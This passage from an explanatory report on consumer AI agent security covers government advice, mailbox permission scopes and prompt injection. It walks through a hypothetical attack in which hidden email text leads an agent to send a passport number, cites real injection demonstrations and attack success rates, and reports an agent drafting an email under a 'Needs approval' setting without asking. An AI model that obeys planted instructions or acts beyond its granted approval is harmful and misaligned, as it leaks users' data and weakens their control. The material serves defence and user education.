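2. Other agents come to rely on its outputs and trust its actions.
3. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and so gains the use of the agent's permissions.
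4. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal, because a trusted agent carried out every action.

A personal agent with a mailbox, a payment card and a third-party add-on is open to much the same attack. The agencies recommend least privilege, credentials that expire when the job is finished, and a fresh check of the agent's permissions before each use. They warn that without that check, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. Singapore's advice against "always allow" gives individual users a practical way to apply the same idea.

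Few of the detailed recommendations are as easy to apply at home. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners mark each of the four main sets of practices as relevant to developers, vendors or operators. A home user is closest to an operator, but the practices for operators include penetration testing, anomaly detection and cryptographic checks before every privileged action.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) summarised the joint guidance in May 2026. The text carried by New Business repeats the advice to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that organisations should settle in advance who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. At home, one person does all five jobs, probably with divided attention. The NCSC also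 considers an agent "not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Few households could meet that standard without a lot of help from the provider.

The centre followed this with interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the measures. Agents should always run in a sandbox, have their own identity and hold only the permissions the task needs. Organisations should block network connections by default where possible, and always be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its network access as well as stopping the program.

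Two points in this advice would help individuals, although the NCSC did not write it for them. The first is its warning against relying on prompts alone. During a long task, the software may compress the text the model is working from and lose an important instruction. An instruction such as "ask me before deleting anything" is therefore safer as a permission setting, if the product has one, than as a prompt typed into the chat. The second is its suggestion that organisations first run experiments in office hours, when people are around to supervise, and only later overnight or at weekends. Similarly, a home user can give a new agent its first tasks while awake and near the phone.

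*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Businesses should tell customers about the agent where it might affect their decisions, have a person check its work regularly, and fix problems quickly. Breaking consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

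All of this protects shoppers without requiring anything of them. But it concerns agents that businesses use, and doesn't cover what happens when a shopper's own agent misreads an accurate price or orders two of something. The authority's closest example is a deal-comparison service whose agent asks customers for their preferences and recommends the cheapest matches. The business must ensure the results are accurate and disclose how much of the market it searched.

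The advice mostly holds users responsible for their own agents' mistakes. AsiaOne reports the Singaporean position that users remain responsible for their agents' actions and may be liable, depending on the circumstances and the law. Bechtloff, a researcher, not a lawyer, says the same about anyone who sends an agent shopping with their credit card.

### Who could carry out each measure

The table sorts the main recommendations by what it would take to follow them, whoever the advice was written for.

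| Measure | Who could carry it out | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Connect only the accounts a task needs | Individual | Knowing what the task needs |
| Use a secondary email account | Individual | A task that doesn't need the main mailbox |
| Start with read-only access | Individual and provider | A read-only option |
| Approve important actions one at a time | Individual and provider | A product that asks before acting |
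| Check the activity history | Individual and provider | A history that a non-expert can read |
| Cap spending | Individual and provider | A limit in the product or on the card |
| Run the agent in a sandbox | Provider, organisation or skilled individual | Technical knowledge |
| Use credentials that expire after the task | Provider and the connected service | How the two systems link up |
| Keep instructions separate from content the agent reads | Provider | The design of the software |
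| Detect unusual behaviour automatically | Provider or organisation | Logs and people to act on alerts |
| Assign an owner, a monitor and an incident reviewer | Organisation | Staff |
| Answer for mistakes by a shop's agent | Business | Consumer law and its enforcement |

Individuals can do only the first two without the provider's help. The next four, which combine the core of the Singaporean advice on important actions with the Isle of Man's spending cap, work only if the provider has built the necessary controls. The Singaporean agencies acknowledge this when they recommend read-only permissions "where possible". Such advice would be more useful if it also covered what to do when a control is missing, such as not connecting the account or choosing another product.

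### Whether people can keep agents to low-risk tasks

Taken literally, the Australian rule excludes much of what people want personal agents for. Companies sell these products to handle email, calendars and shopping, and all three were popular with Muse's early users. A person's main mailbox is rarely "non-sensitive", since it may hold test results, bank messages and other people's private letters. CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?* (2026) gives booking appointments and managing grocery lists as typical uses. A grocery list is fairly harmless, but buying the groceries involves a payment, and a doctor's appointment reveals something about the user's health.

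An agent without access to any account can still do useful tasks, such as comparing flights, finding removal firms in a particular town or looking for a black shirt, and the user can then book, call or buy. This is close to what a chatbot with web search already does, so a person who followed the rule strictly would have little reason to pay for an agent.

A bigger difficulty is that people have to judge the risk before the agent starts, but the harm depends on what it does to finish the task. The incident behind the notice is an awkward example for the directorate because most people would consider booking a gym class a very low-risk task. The six agencies seem to have recognised this problem in May, when they asked for controls to stop agents moving from low-risk to riskier work. Individuals can't build such controls themselves and have to hope that the provider has.

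The rule is easier to follow if it applies to actions rather than whole tasks. An agent could search, read and draft freely, but would have to ask before it sends, pays, deletes or shares. Singapore's advice comes close to this, and it allows some use of email and shopping. A dot that notices a price drop, prepares a refund request and waits for the user to approve it would fit. Limiting an agent's actions makes email use safer but not low-risk, because even an agent that only reads a mailbox passes private messages to the provider and can encounter hidden instructions in them.

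There is still a good case for blunt warnings. *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* (iTnews, September 2026) reports the Australian directorate's view that there is no fix for attacks using hidden instructions. If that is right, users can't remove the danger with better settings, and can only limit what a deceived agent can reach. The Singaporean agencies likewise warn against giving agents the same broad access as human assistants, telling people "you cannot treat them like human assistants" (CNA, *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents*, 2026).

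It would also be odd for the advice to allow households riskier uses than organisations. Even companies with security staff, logs and test environments, which families lack, have been told to keep agents to low-risk tasks. The comparison is imperfect because a company's agent may reach thousands of customers' records and a family's usually can't. Following the rule also takes fairly little effort. Someone who books their own flight loses perhaps half an hour, but could lose the fare if an agent booked the wrong one. The rule is also short enough to remember, applies to every product, and doesn't go out of date when a company redesigns its settings menu.

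The six agencies say their caution is provisional until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. It is good advice for someone deciding whether to connect a first account, but it does little for the millions of people who have already set up an agent. A Muse user with a connected mailbox learns from the Australian notice that connecting it was probably a mistake. The same person learns from the Singaporean advisory to switch to read-only access if possible, stop choosing "always allow", review the activity history and disconnect whatever the agent no longer needs. An agency could easily give the strict rule to beginners and the more detailed steps to people who will use agents for email and shopping anyway.

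### The advice to individuals compared

The final table compares what individuals can learn about three risks: access that is wider than a task needs, hidden instructions, and actions the user cannot undo. It includes the Gradient Institute's guide, since some of its general tips also work for agents, and leaves out guidance written only for organisations and businesses. Most of the sources give some practical advice on access and irreversible actions. Only Singapore's advisory and the Isle of Man's page on agents offer specific measures against hidden instructions, and an individual could not fully carry out either set.

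| Source | Too much access | Hidden instructions | Actions that cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isle of Man, everyday users | Keep sensitive details out of prompts | Mentions the risk, but gives no specific step | Check before clicking, downloading or paying |
| Isle of Man, agents | Grant the fewest permissions, read-only where possible | Treat outside content as untrusted; recognise suspicious phrases | Require approval before high-impact actions |
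| Australian Signals Directorate, August notice | Avoid broad or unrestricted access | No specific step | Keep to low-risk tasks; review, approve and monitor actions |
| Singapore's advisory, in AsiaOne | Connect only necessary accounts; leave out banking, government and health | Watch the agent browse; control who instructs it; use trusted add-ons | Start read-only; approve important actions one at a time |
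| BSI | Share only necessary data and permissions; use separate email addresses | Explains the risk, but gives no specific step in the checklist | Let a person take the last step |
| Which?, in Downes | Check out as a guest; don't save card details | No specific step | Pay by credit card; check the returns policy |
| Gradient Institute | Turn off unwanted AI features | No specific step | Start with tasks that are easy to undo; don't leave final high-stakes decisions to AI |

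## Access to accounts and files

To follow the advice to connect only what a task needs, people must be able to tell what access they are granting and be able to grant less. Email is a good test of whether they can, because a mailbox holds a lot of private material and connecting one was popular with early Muse users.

### What happens when someone connects a mailbox

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and ChatGPT both connect to Gmail through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one company's software use a person's account at another company without seeing the password. Google explains the process to developers. For someone connecting an agent, it has five steps:

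1. Consent. The user presses "connect" in the agent's app and signs in on a Google page, which lists the permissions that the agent's provider wants.
2. Scope. Behind each permission is a scope, a fixed description of which data the software can use and what it can do with them. The provider picks the scopes. The user can refuse, but can't write a narrower one.
3. Token. If the user agrees, Google sends the provider an access token, which works like a temporary key and opens only what the scopes cover. It usually expires after about an hour. For longer access, the provider stores a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens.
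4. Later use. A week later, the user asks about another email. The provider's software uses the refresh token to get a new key and opens the mailbox, without a new consent screen.
5. Revocation. Access ends when the user disconnects the mailbox in the agent's app or removes the agent's access in their Google account settings.

A refresh token can also stop working after six months without use or, if it covers Gmail, after a password change, according to Nango, which sells software for connecting apps. The six-month limit won't stop an agent that checks for new mail every day. Changing the password is more useful, although Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* lists some exceptions, including applications built with Google's Apps Script.

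This system suits an app with one known job. Google advises developers to request each permission only when the app needs it, for example when the user presses "Add to Calendar". An agent may need permissions that nobody predicted, and it may choose its next step while the user is asleep. Chen (2026) points out in *Authorization use cases*, a draft proposal for internet standards, that OAuth is mainly designed for a user who is present and approves a fixed set of permissions upfront.

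Scopes do not limit an agent that uses a website session the user has left open. The agent can do whatever the user could do on the site, unless the provider or the website adds its own restrictions.

### Reading, acting and how long permission lasts

Letting an agent read information carries different risks from letting it act. Once an agent has read a message, the provider's computers have received it, and the user can't undo that. The user can still stop the agent from sending a message, provided that the software asks for approval first. Either kind of permission can cover one task or last until the user withdraws it, as a Gmail connection normally does.

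The agent's settings then determine when it asks before using that connection. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, though not every account or app offers all of them. ChatGPT can always ask, read without asking, carry out low-risk actions without asking, or carry out all supported actions without asking. Users may also be able to approve a single action or choose "Always allow". OpenAI lists sending email and making purchases among the actions that may need additional review.

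These settings don't change the access Google has granted. Someone who switches ChatGPT from "Allow all" to "Always ask" will see more approval prompts, but the stored token still allows ChatGPT to send email. The user has to disconnect the account to remove that access.

The scopes also combine reading and acting. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI lists ChatGPT's Gmail scope as "gmail.modify", which Google describes as "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account". Google's list has no scope that lets an app write drafts but not send them. A user who follows the common advice to let an agent draft but not send must therefore rely on the agent's provider to enforce that limit.

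### How ordinary permissions combine

Permission to read mail and permission to send it are both useful, but an agent that has both can leak mail. It can search for "passport", open a message from a hotel, copy the number and send it to a stranger. It might leak mail by mistake, for instance by forwarding a whole conversation when the recipient needed one line, or because of prompt injection. An agent that could only read mail would still pass messages to its provider but couldn't email them to anyone else, and one that could only send would have nothing from the mailbox to leak.

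Other pairs of permissions have similar effects:

| Permissions | Ordinary use | What the pair also makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail, send mail | Answer messages | Send private messages to an outsider |
| Read mail, use a browser | Find a booking and check in | Enter private details on a website, or use an emailed password-reset link |
| Read files, share files | Organise travel documents | Give an outsider a passport scan |
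| Read mail, create filters | Sort newsletters | Hide future messages, such as bank alerts |

The last pair is easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Gmail* lists a filter-creation tool among those available to Claude. A filter is stored in the mailbox, so it can keep hiding messages after the user has disconnected the agent. Claude also has the file-sharing pair. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, it can read many kinds of file in Google Drive and share, move or bin them. By default, Claude asks for approval before it shares a file or sends an email, but this can break the chain only if the user notices what is wrong with the request.

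A consent screen presents permissions one at a time, and each may look reasonable. The user has to work out what the permissions allow when combined with each other and with accounts connected months earlier.

### Example: finding a flight confirmation

Suppose someone asks an agent when their flight to Italy leaves. The agent needs to search the mailbox, open the airline's confirmation and reply in the chat. It doesn't need to write to anyone else or change anything, and the job should take about a minute.

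| | What the task needs | What a typical Gmail connection grants |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | A search and one confirmation | The whole mailbox |
| Writing | Nothing | Drafts, replies and new messages |
| Organising | Nothing | In Claude, labels, filters and spam marking |
| Duration | One search | Until the user disconnects or the token lapses |
| Data kept afterwards | The departure time, at most | In Claude, the retrieved data, until the user deletes the chat |

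The gap is large, and the current scopes make parts of it unavoidable. Google offers no scope for messages from one sender, a range of dates or the results of one search. Its read-only scope covers all the user's messages and the mailbox settings. A narrower scope covers only labels and headers, which might be enough to find the confirmation but not to read the departure time in it. Other scopes work only while an add-on is running or the user is interacting with it.

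Anthropic says that Claude opens connected data only when a request requires it, and retrieves the minimum needed. If this works as intended, an agent looking for a confirmation email will read that email and ignore the rest of the mailbox. But this doesn't restrict what the agent's access token allows, so it offers the least protection when the agent makes a mistake.

Even the broad grant may not be enough. Claude can detect an attachment to a Gmail message but can't read its contents, so it may fail if the airline put the flight times in a PDF. The user could paste the email into the chat instead of connecting Gmail, but they would probably see the departure time while doing so. Pasting makes more sense for longer jobs, such as planning trains and hotels around the flight.

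Outlook is similar to Gmail in this respect. OpenAI lists permissions for its Outlook app that cover reading, changing and sending mail, changing mailbox settings, and reading and changing contacts. The list also includes "offline_access", the Microsoft permission that lets an app keep its access when the user is away.

### How products let users set and change permissions

Researchers have proposed better controls. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for permission systems that individual users can adjust. In six, users write their rules in ordinary language, such as a sentence about which data to keep private. Five others predict the right permissions from the request or its context, so users set no rules. Several offer phone-style menus with choices such as "Always", "Once" and "Never". One lets users write their own program.

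Michael and Roesner checked the 21 proposals for three qualities and found none that had them all: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. Rules in ordinary language, for instance, are easy to write, but an AI usually has to interpret them and may get them wrong.

A bigger weakness was that only six proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. In another two, the system learned from users' decisions but gave them no way to undo what it had learned. Someone who approved access to a mailbox for one holiday might therefore be unable to stop the system from treating the approval as a lasting preference.

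In May and June 2026, the researchers also tested five commercial agents: Claude, ChatGPT's ordinary chat and agent modes, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer. They connected the chatbots to a Gmail account made for the experiment, asked them to draft and send an email, and repeated the request under each setting. They gave the desktop agents access to a folder. Then they withdrew this access and checked whether the agents could still use it.

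These products were mostly better than the proposals at letting users change permissions later, but they had other problems. In Claude, users could set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude still created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval", and according to the browser's log, the software had marked the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

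A setting called "Needs approval" ought to mean that the agent will ask, even though an unsent draft does little harm and a user who asks for a draft has arguably approved it already. The only stricter setting blocked the tool entirely. Anthropic may have changed this since. According to its current help page, each action needs the user's explicit approval by default.

Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw that permission inside the app. New sessions started without the permission, but an old session kept it, and the user could reopen that session from the history. The only permanent remedies they found were the operating system's own controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

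ChatGPT gave users much less control over their Gmail in agent mode than in ordinary chat mode. Agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and used Gmail there without asking for approval, while chat mode asked for approval for every action covered by a permission.

The test covered five products over a few weeks, and some details are already out of date. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve ChatGPT's actions in advance, but OpenAI's later help page describes several ways to do so. The general problem with permissions may last longer. Michael and Roesner cite an April 2026 review of 18 web agents by Zhang and Wang, which also found permissions that were too coarse, missing or deceptive options for revoking them, and a mismatch between what users selected and what took effect.

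### What people share when they have a choice

Finer controls would help only if people used them well. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about requests in areas such as travel, health and finance. For each type of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time and be asked again, refuse this time and be asked again, or never share it.

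In five of the 20 questions, the researchers added data that the task didn't need. Every question came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect too much. Beforehand, the researchers asked participants about their privacy concerns to make them think more carefully about privacy.

Participants still shared unneeded data more often than they withheld required data. Only 3% never shared unneeded data, while 9% never withheld required data. The main difficulty was recognising what the assistant needed. Participants shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

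Participants' willingness to share data depended heavily on its subject and sensitivity. They chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data. They withheld Social Security numbers 46% of the time, even when the task required them. Older participants were less likely to choose "always share", and people who knew more about AI or used it more tended to share more.

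For travel tasks involving email, participants chose "always share" 34% of the time and "share, but ask next time" 51% of the time. For cloud storage, which in these tasks held documents such as passport scans, the figures were 18% and 56%. The most common choice in both cases was to give permission for one occasion, which a standing Gmail connection does not offer unless the agent's own settings add that option.

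Nobody in the study handed over real data, and the researchers decided what each task needed, so some of the apparent over-sharing may reflect reasonable disagreement. The questions were also easier than a real consent screen in one respect, because participants judged specific items such as a passport number, whereas a person connecting Gmail has to judge permission to "View your email messages and settings". People who struggle to judge specific items are unlikely to do better with such a broad permission.

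Wu and colleagues tried to reduce the number of questions by building a model that predicted participants' choices. It was right 85% of the time overall but only 59% of the time for payment details, and it would have shared about 15% of the data that participants had said never to share. Even a perfect version would copy people's habits, including their tendency to share too much.

In *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a tool designed to interrupt people less often. They first interviewed 15 experienced users of agents in China, and found that even they had an incomplete idea of what the agents collected. The tool hides personal details on web pages from the agent by default, and pauses the agent to ask the user only when the information is highly sensitive. In a small test with 14 people, participants felt their privacy was at less risk and reported no extra mental effort.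 The tool's average accuracy at detecting private information was about 75%, so it would sometimes hide or reveal the wrong thing.

### How the advice holds up

The rule against typing in secrets doesn't cover what an agent can fetch from a connected mailbox, such as a passport scan or a one-time code from a shop. The rule is still worth following, and OpenAI also tells users of its agent not to type passwords into messages. But users would learn more about what they are exposing by searching the mailbox for "passport", "password" and "test results" before connecting it, because the agent will be able to find the same messages.

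Users can apply least privilege only as far as the product lets them narrow the agent's access. In the flight confirmation example, a user can leave Drive, contacts and the calendar disconnected, but can't limit the Gmail connection to airline messages. OpenAI advises against requests like "Check my email and handle everything." This advice is useful because a specific request gives the agent less reason to open other messages or act on them, although it doesn't reduce what the agent is able to do.

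A separate account offers stronger protection because it doesn't depend on the agent behaving well. If the traveller booked the flight with a secondary email address, the agent can find the confirmation there without access to family letters or bank messages. The traveller could also forward just the confirmation to that address. The protection weakens as the second mailbox fills with bookings and password resets. According to Notebookcheck, ChatGPT's Plus and Pro plans also let people use several Gmail accounts in the same conversation. Adding the main mailbox for one task therefore gives the agent access to both.

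Read-only access gives stronger protection when it is built into the token than when only the agent's software enforces it. If the token is read-only, Google will refuse any attempt to send a message, even if the agent's software fails. If the user has only chosen "Allow read actions" in ChatGPT, the software is supposed to ask before sending, but its token may still permit sending. Users can check whether the consent screen mentions sending to find out which kind they have. Neither kind prevents a leak if the agent can also use a browser.

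A read-only product may also gain write access later. In May 2025, Anthropic said its Gmail integration could not create or modify emails. By August 2026, Claude could send, reply to and forward them, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails*. Someone who connected a mailbox in 2025 because Claude could only read it would need to reconsider that decision.

Spending limits protect money but don't prevent leaks, since an agent can send someone's private email to a stranger without spending anything. A limit on the card is safer than one in the agent's settings because it still works if the agent or its software fails. The limit should cover total spending, since an agent could buy the same thing five times and stay under a limit on each purchase. The agent doesn't need a card to find a flight confirmation.

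Regular review helps users find forgotten connections. Google lets users see which linked apps have access to Gmail and remove that access. Some connections also offer a time limit, according to Google's help pages, which would suit a single trip. But a review can't stop a leak that takes seconds, and removing access doesn't bring back data the provider already holds. OpenAI notes that disconnecting a Google app doesn't automatically delete existing chats or saved memories. Pausing a task that responds to new email stops that task but leaves the mailbox connected.

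A full clean-up means disconnecting the account, checking that Google no longer lists the agent, and deleting any chats and memories that contain private information. Disconnecting as soon as a task is finished is easier than remembering to review a connection that sits unused for months. Someone who uses an agent to find flight details twice a year can reconnect the mailbox each time.

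## Hidden instructions in emails, files and web pages

Disconnecting a mailbox after each task shortens the time in which an outsider can misuse the agent's access. With prompt injection, an outsider can do so without a password, by planting an instruction where the agent will read it, such as in an email, a shared file or a comment on a web page.

### Why an agent can mistake an email for an order

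A language model receives everything as one stream of text, including the provider's rules, the user's request and whatever the agent has just fetched. The agent's software usually labels the parts, and providers train their models to give the user's instructions priority over instructions in an email. However, the model processes the labels the same way as the rest of the text, so training makes it likely to follow them but can't guarantee that it will.

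*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) explains that what an item on a web page can do in a browser depends on what the item is and where it came from. A button can submit an order, but a plain heading can't, whatever words it contains. An agent, however, reads the page as text or as a screenshot, so the words in the heading can cause it to press the button. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses the user's authority on behalf of someone who has none.

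Sticking to reputable websites offers only limited protection, because other companies supply much of their content. Iqbal cites research that found third-party content on 92% of web pages. In his own sample of 1,270 pages, the browser's standard records listed 58.7% of third-party items as the website's own. An agent can therefore mistake an advertiser's text on a shop's page for the shop's.

Providers also cannot simply train agents to ignore every instruction they find. A stranger's email might include the instruction "Please confirm the number of guests by Friday", which the user probably wants the agent to deal with. The agent has to judge whether following an instruction serves the user's request, and a skilled attacker will write one that seems to serve it.

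### From an email to a stolen passport number

Suppose the traveller to Italy has connected a mailbox and told an agent to deal with messages about the trip as they arrive. An attack could go like this:

1. A criminal sends an email that looks like a routine notice from a hotel. It also contains text meant for an AI, which the traveller wouldn't see even after opening the message.
2. The new email starts the agent. The traveller is at work and hasn't clicked anything.
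3. The software passes the email to the model along with the traveller's request.
4. The planted text presents a passport number as something the hotel needs for check-in. The model accepts this and plans a search for the number.
5. The agent searches the mailbox and finds the number in an old message. Its access token covers the whole mailbox, so Google allows the search.
6. The agent sends the number to the criminal.
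7. The agent reports that it has dealt with the hotel's message.

The traveller allowed every action in this list, and nobody broke into anything. The attack worked because three conditions held at once. Removing any one of them would have protected the passport number.

| Condition | In this case | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | A mailbox containing a passport number | The agent has nothing worth stealing |
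| Untrusted content | The criminal's email | The criminal can't reach the agent |
| A way to send or act | Permission to send email | The criminal may mislead the model, but the number stays in the mailbox |

The third condition covers more than email. Iqbal lists attacks in which crafted links made agents leak email and calendar data, so preventing an agent from sending email isn't enough if it can still open web addresses it chooses.

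Stealing money is even easier if the agent can make payments, because it doesn't have to find any secrets first. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers asked Comet, an AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, the shop's appearance was enough for Comet to fill in the saved address and card details without asking and complete the purchase within seconds.

### How this differs from phishing

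Phishing also starts with a deceptive message, but it has to persuade a person to click, log in or pay. Advice such as Stop, Think, Check works at that moment because the person reading the message can decide to ignore it. In the passport case, the agent reads the message and decides what to do. The traveller may never see the email, or may see it only after the agent has sent the passport number.

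| | Phishing | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the message | A person | An agent |
| What must be convincing | What the person can see | What reaches the model, including text hidden from people |
| What causes the harm | The person clicks, logs in or pays | The agent uses access it already has |
| Where an attacker can practise | On people, who may report it | On their own account with the same product |
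| What helps most | Pausing and checking the sender | Limiting what the agent can read, send and pay for |

Attackers can practise on their own copy of an agent, and an injection that works there has a good chance of working on other people's copies, at least until the provider notices. Practice helps less with phishing emails because people differ from one another far more than copies of an agent do, so an email that fools one person may not fool their neighbour.

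Unlike people, agents don't get tired, and a well-trained one may catch a forged sender that its user would miss. But agents also read messages that a person would delete after seeing only the subject line.

One email can target both a person and the agent that handles their mail. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes a campaign that the company Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target company, included invoices for around $88,000, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The emails mostly went to financial controllers and contained fake earlier replies to make them look like part of a conversation. A controller with good anti-fraud training could have spotted all of that. The emails also contained an invisible instruction for any agent that summarised the controller's mail or acted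 on it.

An agent that only writes summaries can still do damage. If the hidden text leads it to describe the invoice as routine, a busy controller may approve the payment without opening the email. The old rule of calling the supplier on a known number would still prevent the loss, as long as a person makes the payment.

The Isle of Man's advice to look out for phrases like "ignore instructions" wouldn't help the controller, who couldn't see the instruction. Looking for such phrases isn't very reliable for software either. When Google searched the web for them, most of the matches were harmless, and many came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

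### From an early warning to real attacks

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, warned about this problem in July 2023, when few people had an AI system that could act on their accounts. It called indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive through outside content, an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into other applications.

Researchers have since demonstrated it in several widely used products. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that one flaw, EchoLeak, let attackers take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by the user. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* reports that Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry, and that an email with hidden instructions compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research tool.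 According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), four research teams broke AI agents in ten days in July 2026. One attack targeted Claude for Chrome, and another poisoned an agent's memory. Poisoned memory is especially awkward for users because an agent may keep using a planted note long after they have deleted the email it came from.

These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often criminals use them. The best evidence of their frequency comes from Google, which searched Common Crawl, an archive that stores 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of such attacks, used Gemini to assess whether each passage looked out of place, and then checked the results by hand.

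Most of the hidden instructions were fairly tame. Some website owners hid pranks that told AI assistants to change their tone. Others wanted AI summaries to include certain facts or to recommend their business over its competitors. Many site owners told AI agents to stay away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Only a few injections were meant to steal data, and these were crude. Several sites contained commands to delete the files on a user's computer, but Google considered these unlikely to work.

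Google's survey found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give the number of malicious pages, so they could still be very rare. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents, which is a stronger conclusion than the data support.

The survey also left out most social media and every page behind a login, and it could not find attacks in private email. Email is probably a better way than a web page for a criminal to reach someone's agent, because the criminal can send it directly to a chosen person instead of waiting for an agent to visit.

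More recent reports suggest that criminals have noticed this. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that they were developing tools to target agents. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Security companies have a reason to publicise such emails because they sell protection against them. Finding the emails also doesn't show that any agent obeyed them. Criminals are clearly attempting these attacks, but nobody has a good estimate yet of how many consumers have lost money or data.

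### How often attacks succeed

Companies that build AI models publish test results in documents called system cards. An attack success rate in a system card means little without the defences in place and the number of attempts, because an attacker who can try 15 times has a much better chance than one who can try once.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. The test used 1,810 attacks that tried to make agents steal data, destroy it, take over a computer or move money. With OpenAI's safeguards switched on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

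The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own browser test, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. Anthropic's results look better still, but the two companies may have used different attacks and safeguards, so their Gray Swan figures don't show which company's agent is safer.

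| Test | Attempts | Defences | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | Up to 15 per scenario | Model training and OpenAI's safeguards | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 5 | Up to 15 per scenario | Model training, possibly more | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Astra | Average per query | Model training, possibly more | 0.21% |
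| OpenAI's internal test, GPT-6 Sol | Average per query | Model training, possibly more | 2.87% |
| Dots, emails in bulk | 16,600 attack emails in 100 runs | Model training and rules on when to ask the user | 0 |
| Dots, emails refined after each failure | 2,638 attempts in 100 series | Model training and rules on when to ask the user | 0 |

Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. If OpenAI used the same attacks on both models, they succeeded almost 14 times as often against Sol as against Astra. Most people choose an agent by its price and features, and may not know which model it runs on or how well that model resists injection.

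The tests of Dots are the most relevant to consumers because they cover a complete product. In the bulk test, OpenAI gave each simulated user 500 emails. An AI had written 166 of them to trick the agent into revealing private information, forwarding mail or diverting payments, and it knew what tools the agent had and when the agent was supposed to ask for approval. The agent made no scored mistakes. In the cases that OpenAI inspected, the agent commonly flagged the suspicious request, did not carry it out, and told or consulted the user.

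It isn't very realistic for a third of an inbox to be attacks, though, and the number of them may have made the agent more cautious. The second test, in which the attacks also failed, partly addresses this objection. The attacking AI refined a single email after each failure, and each new version went to an agent that hadn't seen the earlier ones.

Human testers found that early versions of Dots needed stricter rules on revealing sensitive information and asking for confirmation. OpenAI changed the rules and retested some of the scenarios, but says it is still addressing "known vulnerabilities". The testers' successful attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, and either a very permissive request from the user or advanced techniques across several apps. Many were hard to repeat.

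These figures go out of date quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the one for GPT-6 Astra. Recent models are much harder to fool, so attack success rates from 2024 or 2025 probably exaggerate the danger of the best current agents. But the companies chose what to test and publish, and real attackers can look for whatever the tests missed.

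### Why a low rate can still matter

An attack that rarely works can still be worth sending many times. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for the two rates from OpenAI's internal test.

| Number of attempts | At 0.21% per attempt | At 2.87% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 2.87% |
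| 15 | 3.1% | 35.4% |
| 100 | 19.0% | 94.6% |
| 365 | 53.6% | Over 99.9% |

At the lower rate, an agent that faced one strong attack a day for a year would have a slightly more than 50% chance of failing at least once.

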